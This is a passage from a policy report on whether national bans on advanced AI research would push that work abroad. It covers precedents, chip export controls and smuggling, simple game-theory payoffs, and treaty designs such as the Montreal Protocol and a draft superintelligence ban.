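In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can learn which natural changes to worry about. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later let 10 of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals. There is little sign that American scientists emigrated, perhaps because they expected the money to return and had other viruses to study. But the pause applied only to government funding, so a privately funded laboratory could legally have continued.

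President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025 and went further by also telling agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. A government can easily avoid funding restricted research that moves abroad, but it has much less influence over research that others pay for. The order called for a strategy on that research too.

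Research relocated much faster when Mexico restricted solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. In 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of an American start-up called Make Sunsets, released two balloons in Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments. By February the company was launching balloons near Reno, Nevada. Almost everything it needed fitted in a vehicle, and the "cooling credits" it sold were worth the same to customers wherever it launched the balloons.

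In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), the economist Daniel Wilson studied a gentler pressure than a ban, the tax credits that many American states offer companies for doing research there. Wilson found that a credit raised research spending in the state that offered it, but decreases in other states offset nearly all of the increase, so the effect on the country as a whole was close to zero. If companies will move research for a tax credit, they would presumably move it to avoid a ban. However, shifting a budget from Ohio to Indiana is far easier than moving to a country with different visas, laws and suppliers. Wilson's result is therefore better read as an upper limit on how easily research moves than as a forecast for AI.

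### What makes research move

| Case | Restriction | Mainly affected | What moved | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, 2021 | Ban | Firms | World total recovered in six months | About half of China's mining |
| Stem cells, 2001–09 | Funding limit | Academics | A few scientists, more joint work abroad | Over half of expected US output at first, little by 2007 |
| Embryo editing | Bans and funding limits | One scientist, then firms | Start-up reported to be looking for a host | Nearly all attempts at pregnancy |
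| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Voluntary moratorium, then a city ban | Academics | A few scientists, some only briefly | Selected experiments, for about seven months each time |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Funding pause | Academics | Little sign of movement | 11 of 21 projects |
| Geoengineering, 2023 | Announced ban | One firm | The whole project, within weeks | Almost nothing |
| State tax credits | None, only a price difference | Firms | Nearly all of the extra spending | Almost nothing nationally |

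Firms moved more readily than academics in these cases. Most of the firms faced bans and most of the academics faced funding limits, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the kind of restriction. The constrained countries in Vakili and colleagues' study provide a little evidence on this, because academics there faced something close to a ban and many seem to have worked on other things instead of leaving. Frontier developers are firms, so bitcoin and geoengineering are the more worrying precedents for a ban on AI research.

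The work that moved fastest used equipment that people could ship or replace easily. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and works almost anywhere with electricity and a basic internet connection. AI chips are just as easy to ship, and a company can rent them abroad without shipping anything. But mining machines work separately, while the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and usually have to sit close together on very fast connections. A developer couldn't easily scatter such a run across hundreds of sheds in the desert, as China's miners did. The run would need a large data center, and if no existing one has room, building one can take years. Small experiments don't need a large data center, so developers could move or hide them as easily as miners moved or hid their machines.

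Whether restricted work moves also depends on whether a host is ready. American mining companies had power and space when the Chinese machines were shut down, and Nevada had no rule against Iseman's balloons. Preventive is still looking for a host. Several countries want AI data centers, including the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI agreed in 2025 to help build a very large one. Bitcoin miners could also provide sites. Listed mining companies have announced over $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, and they already have the land and power connections that take newcomers longest to obtain. But a host may change its mind, as Kazakhstan did, especially if AI caused an accident in that country.

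A large private reward gives people a reason to move when their work is restricted. Miners could earn money on the day they plugged their machines in again. A university biologist who emigrated to study stem cells could hope for better results and perhaps a famous paper, but would give up a great deal at home. Gilbert's trip to Porton Down shows that academics will also travel when the reward is large enough. AI research offers one of the largest private rewards of any technology, which is its biggest difference from the virus and stem cell research that stayed put.

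Finally, someone has to be willing to pay for the result wherever it comes from. The bitcoin network pays a miner in Texas the same as one in Sichuan. Parents who want to avoid a terrible disease may fly to Abu Dhabi. But a public agency that funds research usually cares very much where the laboratory is. Most people who use a chatbot don't know where it was trained, and the popularity of Chinese open-weight models suggests that many businesses don't mind. Banks, hospitals and government departments are more particular, and a developer that moved abroad in defiance of a ban could lose their business.

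AI research and bitcoin mining are therefore the only cases here that have all four features to some degree. The main difference between them is that AI research depends more on people. Mining machines need an electrician and someone to replace the fans, while a frontier developer needs hundreds of researchers who know how to work together, and many of them have asked for a slowdown. If AI models take over most of the research, that difference will shrink and laboratories will become easier to move.

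## What one country can do about research abroad

A country that bans dangerous research can make it more expensive for companies to move that research abroad, even though it can't send inspectors into foreign laboratories. It can punish its own citizens and companies wherever they do the research, keep the results out of its home market, and withhold the chips they would need abroad. Each of these measures raises m, the cost of moving in the two-company example.

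### Punishing companies wherever they act

Countries mostly punish what people do on their own territory, but they can also apply their laws to their citizens and companies abroad. The United States did this in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, after investigators caught American companies bribing senior officials around the world. No country had tried to criminalize bribery outside its own borders before, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025). The Act covers companies with securities registered in the United States, along with their officers, employees and agents, so a company can't avoid it by having a foreign agent pay the bribe.

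American officials knew that foreign rivals would keep paying bribes. According to *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and U.S. Persons*, a cabinet task force concluded in 1976 that the world needed a treaty, so that competing firms from every nation would face the same rules. Other countries wouldn't agree to one, and Congress bound only American companies. Gutterman writes in *Easier Done Than Said* that Congress wanted high standards even if they made American companies less competitive.

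The 1977 American law against bribing foreign officials does seem to have hurt American firms. In *Forbidden Payment*, the economist James Hines used four indicators of American business activity in countries where bribery was common, and found a sharp fall after 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important, which in this report's terms means that leakage was high. But the late 1970s were turbulent in many of these countries for other reasons, so the law may not explain the whole fall.

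For two decades prosecutions were rare, and American firms believed the law held them to an unfair standard, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016). They had a strong interest in seeing their rivals bound too. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a convention that requires each country to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Until then, some members, including Germany, had let companies deduct such bribes from their taxes. Prosecutions became common only after agreements like this one, partly because governments began to cooperate much more widely.

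So a country can bind its own companies first and its rivals later, but in this case that took 20 years, and China did not sign the convention. According to Gutterman, politicians accepted such an expensive rule because they couldn't defend bribery in public. They can easily defend AI research by talking about medicine or national security. A president can also pause enforcement of such a law without Congress repealing it, as President Trump did with the Act early in his second term.

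A ban on AI research could follow the same model and forbid American companies and citizens from doing the work anywhere. Sanders and Casar would apply their ban to any "person or entity", but their summary doesn't say whether that includes Americans working abroad. The United States set a precedent within the AI industry in October 2022, when it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the office that runs export controls, mentions such controls on "U.S. person" activities.

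A law that applied abroad only to the country's own citizens would miss many researchers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions in 2019, only 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, and 27% had taken it in China. Many of those educated abroad have probably become American citizens since, but any who haven't could resign, go home and do the banned work legally.

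A law that applied to American companies wherever they operate would reach further, because just five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Congress could forbid all five from renting out chips for banned research, in any country.

Suppose a company that moves still has assets of 8 at home, and the authorities have a one-in-eight chance of proving what it did abroad and seizing them. That adds 1 to the expected cost of moving. The company can reduce that cost by taking its assets with it.

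### Closing the home market

A government can also forbid anyone to sell a product in the country if banned research helped to make it. A company would then have to choose between the research and its customers in that country, wherever its laboratory is. The rule would also apply to foreign companies, unlike a law that covers only citizens.

The European Union is the best-known user of this kind of power. Companies often follow its rules worldwide because they want European customers and don't want to make two versions of their products. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung examined whether it would extend to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act were likely to lead companies to change the products they sell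 elsewhere and other governments to copy the law. They thought the product changes were especially likely among large American technology companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk.

The Brussels effect is weaker when a company can cheaply sell different versions of a product in different places. This is a problem for a research ban because a company could sell its old, legal model at home and its new one everywhere else. The old model already exists, so continuing to sell it costs almost nothing.

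Officials would also struggle to tell which products to exclude. A chatbot designed by people might give the same answers as one designed by AI agents, so the government would have to inspect sellers' training records and exclude sellers that refused access. A company could still use a banned model's outputs to train a second model that looked legal. Open-weight models would be even harder to exclude, because nobody has to buy them.

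The threat is strongest against companies that depend on American customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An American company that lost its home market would therefore have trouble replacing it in China. In the two-company example, the lead is worth 10. If a tenth of that came from home customers the company couldn't replace, closing the market would make it lose another 1 by moving. A company that expected to profit from superintelligence without selling it would lose nothing more.

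### Who has the chips and the researchers

Withholding chips makes the research harder, and the United States is unusually well placed to do it. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American companies design most of these chips. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

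| | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Making of leading AI chips | A little, since 2025 | Huawei, under 4% of Nvidia's output | Nearly all, in Taiwan |
| Workplace of NeurIPS authors, 2019 | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Workplace of NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 42% | 28% | 30% |

Researchers are less concentrated than chips, and the American share is falling. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017. But those already there tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked in the United States in 2019. Six years later, after visa troubles, a pandemic and a series of espionage cases, 87 were still there and only ten had gone to China. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot,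 which makes the Kimi models, so even a few departures can matter a great deal.

### The export rules in late 2026

The United States can block sales of chips that never enter the country. Its foreign direct product rule claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, so it can forbid TSMC to supply a data center in Dubai. It also restricts exports of the machines that make chips, which stops other countries from building their own supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended these machine controls. The Netherlands has to cooperate, because the most advanced machines come from a Dutch company, ASML.

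US rules on chip exports have changed direction several times. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces them from October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later and announced worldwide licensing in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce this requirement. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip slightly below the best. By the end of May 2026, according to Mathur's (2026) *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, officials had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested for Chinese companies, though many of those approved never shipped.

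Until November 2026 the rules covered where chips went but not who used them, so engineers in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models.

A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The rule can also apply to chips installed long ago if the data center starts renting them to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

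This matters for a research ban because renting chips abroad is the cheapest way to move a project. But the rule is aimed at Chinese companies and would do little to stop an American one from leaving. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with American headquarters. The rule also abolished a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a company can copy them abroad without shipping anything. To enforce a ban, Congress would have to apply these rules to American companies and restore the control on weights.

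### Smuggling

Chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That is enough for 66 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 operations each. The estimate draws on indictments and news reports about chips that went missing on the way to buyers, and on reports of how much Chinese dealers sell. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

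In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Customs figures also look suspicious. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that he told senators on 3 December that he now believed it was happening.

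The controls have still held China back. The smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's stock, and after four years of trying to get more, China has roughly a seventh of the American total. ChinaTalk estimates that for each additional tenth of China's rented computing power the new rule blocks, China's most advanced computing will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would delay it by more than five months. That is a short delay for such an elaborate rule, and the estimate assumes that officials will enforce it.

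Congress may soon require chips to report their location. Nvidia has already built software that could show which country a chip is in, but it opposes a law that would require such checks. Tavenner (2026) notes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that policymakers increasingly see location checks as a good way to detect smuggling. The checks would also help enforce a ban on research, though a chip's location doesn't show who is logged in to it or what it is computing.

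### Controls can make a shared ban harder

A government's chip controls may make it harder to persuade other countries to join its ban. The current American controls exist largely to keep the United States ahead of China. Sanders and Casar would instead use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, but the two policies could look the same to Beijing. Amodei has written that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead in AI. That may reassure Congress, but it gives China little reason to take part.

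Wiblin takes the opposite view, that stronger controls would improve the American negotiating position if the country ever wanted a treaty. The earlier example of a leader and a challenger shows how either view could be right. The challenger refuses a ban because it gets 2 if both stop and 3 if both race. If chip controls reduce its payoff from racing to 1, it prefers the ban, as Wiblin would expect. But the controls also put the challenger further behind, and a ban would keep it there. If stopping is then worth only 0.5 to the challenger, it refuses again.

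The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for a ban it could verify, which would make stopping more attractive to China. But China could use the chips it gained to break the ban.

### Could the companies leave California?

A state has even fewer tools than a country, since California can't control exports or stop anyone from crossing its borders. Wiblin nevertheless argues that companies can't realistically avoid California's proposed rules by leaving. They couldn't move all their researchers out within months, and on Wiblin's timeline the next few months matter most. Within limits, the rules could also apply to any company that does business in California, though companies might argue in court that the state was regulating beyond its borders.

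The argument is convincing for the first few months. A company that ordered everyone to leave would lose staff to competitors in the middle of a race.

California's hold on a company is much weaker over several years. The company could open an office in Texas and do all its hiring there. If a fifth of its staff left and were replaced each year, about half of its people would be outside California after three years and two-thirds after five, without anyone having to move. The new recruits wouldn't need visas, and the company could keep using data centers it rents in other states. It would still have to give up its Californian customers if the courts let California apply its rules to companies that sell there.

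Leaving the United States would take longer because the company would also need chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic had the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The world had the equivalent of about 17 million at the time, according to Stanford HAI. If 18% of that was outside the United States and China, a company of Anthropic's size would have needed almost 40% of the computing power there, more than anyone could rent at short notice.

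By 2031, companies might be able to move banned research outside the United States, China and Europe. Very large data centers planned in other countries add up to almost 24 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. That would power about 17 million H100s, as much computing power as the world had at the end of 2025. Gulf states can offer cheap energy and quick permits, and other governments are also competing for data centers.

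These hosts have weaknesses. Some of the planned data centers will never open, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The United Arab Emirates has about 3,000 of the AI authors and inventors counted by Stanford HAI, compared with about 220,000 in the United States, so a company would have to bring its own researchers. Above all, the hosts need chips that the United States can withhold, so a Gulf state that welcomed companies fleeing an American ban would risk losing its supply. The November rule already requires a licence for chips sent to the Emirates, except in deals that involve only preapproved organizations.

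The United States could lose this power if another country learned to make competitive chips, but that doesn't look likely soon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

### Which companies would still move

Suppose chip controls that cover American companies add 1 to the cost of moving, m, as punishment abroad and the loss of the home market each did. Together the three measures raise m from 1 to 4. If the expected penalty for breaking the law at home is 5, a company that wants to continue the research will still prefer to move.

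As before, a company gets 8 − m or 3 − m if it moves and 6 or 0 if it stays and obeys, depending on what its rival does. The rival may now be a foreign company, which doesn't have to move.

| Company | m | If the foreign rival stops | If the foreign rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company, no measures | 1 | Moves | Moves |
| Typical company, all three measures | 4 | Stays | Stays |
| Typical company, no chip controls | 3 | Stays | Could go either way |
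| Challenger that gets only 2 if everyone stops | 4 | Moves | Stays |
| Startup running small experiments | 1 | Moves | Moves |
| Company with five times as much at stake | 4 | Moves | Moves |

The typical company stays if all three measures are in place. Without chip controls, which today exempt American companies in several likely host countries, it has no clear reason to stay if a foreign rival proceeds. The challenger moves abroad only if it would be alone in the lead, because its payoff is then 4 instead of 2.

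The startup has no customers, few assets and little need for chips, so none of the measures affects it much. Its experiments may be too small to matter, but the next clever idea could come from a company like this. A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence might value everything at stake in the race five times as highly. It would then gain 10 or 15 by proceeding, so losing 4 wouldn't stop it.

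The cost of moving, m, will also fall as foreign data centers open. If it started at 4 and fell by half a point a year, it would reach 3 after two years, and from then on the typical company would follow a foreign rival abroad. Congress could make up for this with tougher rules, but it would have to keep tightening them.

The three measures don't stop the foreign rival. Closing the American market reduces its payoff from 8 to 7 if it proceeds alone, still more than the 6 it would get by stopping. The typical American company then stays at home with a payoff of 0. Before the measures, it could have moved abroad and gotten 2, so even a company that had sincerely asked for the ban would now have a reason to lobby for its repeal.

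## The same race between governments

If the United States bans dangerous research and China doesn't, the American government is in the same position as a company that stops alone. Its AI industry falls behind, and an accident in a Chinese laboratory could still harm its citizens. So a national ban can end the race between companies at home but leave a similar race between governments, in which each prefers to allow the research as long as the other does.

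The payoffs from the two-company example can describe this choice too.

| | China bans | China allows |
|---|---|---|
| US bans | US gets 6, China gets 6 | US gets 0, China gets 8 |
| US allows | US gets 8, China gets 0 | US gets 3, China gets 3 |

Each government does better by allowing the research, whatever the other does, so both get 3 when they could have had 6 if both had banned it. Among companies, an expected penalty of 4 ended the race, but no court or police force can impose one on the United States or China. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but either country can veto them.

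### How governments differ from companies

A national ban has to bind every company that can afford the research. An agreement between governments needs fewer parties, because the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI computing power. But an agreement between just these two could still be temporary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

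Governments also bear more of the harm from a catastrophe, because it would kill their own citizens, while a company can't lose more than it owns. In the earlier example, a lead was worth 10, and a 10% chance of losing 20 reduced that to 8. If a government would lose 60 instead of 20, proceeding alone is worth only 4, and the government would rather stop if the other one stopped, which makes this an assurance game.

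Military stakes, however, strengthen the incentive to race. If the lead is worth 20 because it brings military dominance, proceeding alone is worth 14 even after allowing for the catastrophe, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Military stakes also make falling behind worse. In the original assurance game, a player needed to be more than 75% sure that its rival would abstain before abstaining itself. If abstaining alone is worth −10 instead of 0, because the other side could then dictate terms, the player needs to be about 93% sure.

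The first nuclear test shows how much danger a government may accept under this pressure. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recalls that the physicist Edward Teller realized in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Teller's calculations were flawed, but the physicists stayed worried until the test in July 1945. The United States had started its bomb project partly out of fear that Nazi Germany was building a bomb. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the United States, still at war with Japan, went ahead with it.

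Finally, governments deal with each other for decades and on many subjects. If China broke an agreement on AI, the United States could respond with tariffs as well as AI research of its own. As in the repeated game between companies, such threats work only if the other side detects the cheating in time and a short lead isn't enough to win permanently.

### What the United States and China have said

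Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. In September he also said that the large American defence budget would not protect the country if China won. He told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

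In either game, a government does better to proceed if it expects its rival to, so we can't tell from Bessent's argument what the United States would do if China offered to stop. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), sounds more like a description of a prisoner's dilemma.

China's first response to Dario Amodei's September essay was hostile. The essay called for cooperation with China on pacing, but also for continued limits on the chips China can buy. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, explaining the Chinese objection, asked "what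 exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power.

Chinese officials also fear falling behind. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote that foreign AI could now find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacking, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. A ban that froze the American lead would not remove that fear.

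### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They put no limit on research. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said AI development must always remain under human control.

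In early November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect this (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither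 government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement also covers only military uses of AI, so a laboratory could build superintelligence without breaking it.

Trump went a little further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or dates. Earlier that week, in Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, and that Beijing opposed the new American rule on renting chips abroad.

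By early December the two governments had agreed to talk, warn each other and keep humans in military decisions. The published results don't mention an offer by either side to stop dangerous research if the other did. So nobody seems to have tested the prediction in Bessent's argument that "China won't pause".

### What holds a treaty together

The economist Scott Barrett has studied self-enforcing treaties since the 1990s. Countries keep to these treaties because they would lose by leaving, so no world government is needed to punish countries that break them.

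The earlier example of five companies shows how this can work for five states. Each state that gives up the research loses 3 and adds 1 to the safety of all five. If four states join a treaty, each member gains 4 in safety and ends up 1 better off. But a member that left would avoid the loss of 3 and still gain 3 in safety from the other three members, so it would end up 3 better off instead of 1.

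Suppose instead that the treaty takes effect only once four states have joined, and lapses if membership falls below four. With four members, any state that left would end the treaty and get 0, so none leaves. The threat to end the treaty is credible because the three remaining members would each gain 3 in safety but give up 3, so they would have no reason to continue.

The fifth state still gets 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining. If the members restrict trade with outsiders, and this reduces its payoff from staying out by more than 2, the fifth state does better by joining.

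Barrett found that without such measures, cooperation can be hardest to sustain when it is worth the most. If each state's restraint adds 2 to everyone's safety instead of 1, each of the five would gain 7 if all cooperated. But as few as two states would benefit from restraining themselves even if the other three refused. Nobody would therefore believe the members if they threatened to abandon the treaty because one had left, so members leave until only two remain. Those two get 1 each, and the three outsiders get 4 each.

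AI may be different, because a single reckless project could cause the catastrophe. Restraint might then achieve nothing until every capable state had joined, so a treaty would need all of them to join. That would give each member a strong reason to stay, but it would also let any one of these states block the treaty by refusing to sign.

An entry rule would address part of the American worry. The United States could ratify a ban that binds it only once China has ratified too, so an open Chinese refusal would never leave it with 0. The rule would not stop a state from signing and then cheating in secret.

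### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both an entry rule and trade limits. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and buying refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

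Every country now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty even survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Using air measurements, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could discover the problem without permission to enter a factory, but they couldn't detect an illegal AI training run this way because it leaves no such trace in the air.

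Limiting CFCs through the Montreal Protocol was also easier than banning AI research would be. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of over $1.3 trillion, even if no other country took part. A government with payoffs like that will make the cuts whatever its rivals do. Chemical companies also soon had substitutes to sell, whereas a government that believes AI offers military dominance won't find a harmless substitute for it.

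The treaty's trade rule most relevant to AI never came into use. Members considered banning imports from countries outside the treaty of products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible, because customs officers couldn't tell which products to stop. A model whose abilities came from banned research would be just as hard to recognize.

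### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but gives nobody the power to inspect for violations. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing the treaty, it set up a vast secret weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on an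 inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial secrets without catching violations.

The treaty survived the discovery that the Soviet Union had cheated. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the treaty existed and still had nuclear ones, so the cheating didn't leave it defenceless. A ban on AI research might not survive a breach so easily if the cheat could gain a permanent advantage.

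### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one of the most detailed proposals for a worldwide ban. The United States and China would lead the ban through an executive council that other powerful states could join later.

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Allowed without approval |
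| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |

The draft's upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, member states would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and let inspectors monitor what the chips compute. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, it could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years to perform 10^24.

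More efficient methods would weaken this limit over time, as they would the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. After five years at that rate, the same ability would take 1/243 as many operations, and the 16 chips could do in about a week what would once have taken them five years. A single discovery can bring even faster progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by saving about two years of ordinary progress.

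The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or that could defeat the inspections. It exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would probably mean that someone had been doing banned research.

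States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, a little like the ozone fund. States that refused would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could apply economic sanctions and visa bans, and then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The ban would last until researchers had spent years successfully solving misalignment problems, which might take decades.

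The draft may already be partly out of date. It aims to stop progress before companies train models that can do much of AI research on their own. Scher and colleagues say that after that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive inspections. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude could lead about a quarter of the company's research and development tasks.

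### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

Inspections would show each government how advanced the other's AI was. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies can pace more easily if they see each other's progress. But such knowledge can also be dangerous, according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. In their model, each player in a race chooses how much safety to give up for performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

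Two rivals that learn they are far apart may relax, since the leader has time to be careful and the follower has little hope of winning. If they learn they are close, they may both neglect safety. Which effect matters more depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. Public knowledge of the rivals' positions makes disaster more likely when the race is highly decisive, but makes everyone better off when it is less so.

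Suppose two governments are equally likely to be level or far apart in the race, and run a 5% risk of disaster if they don't know which. In a decisive race, they might run a 10% risk if they learn they are level and a 2% risk if they learn they are far apart. The average is 6%, which is higher than if they didn't know. In a less decisive race, the risk might be only 6% when they know they are level and still 2% when they know they are far apart. The average is then 4%, so knowing makes them safer.

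Bessent describes an extremely decisive race when he says nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and most measurements put the two countries less than a year apart. If both are right, sharing more information about capabilities could make the race worse. A treaty that stopped the race would avoid this as long as it held, but if it collapsed, each government would start racing again knowing exactly how close the other was. A channel for reporting incidents reveals much less, and it might persuade both sides that the danger is real.

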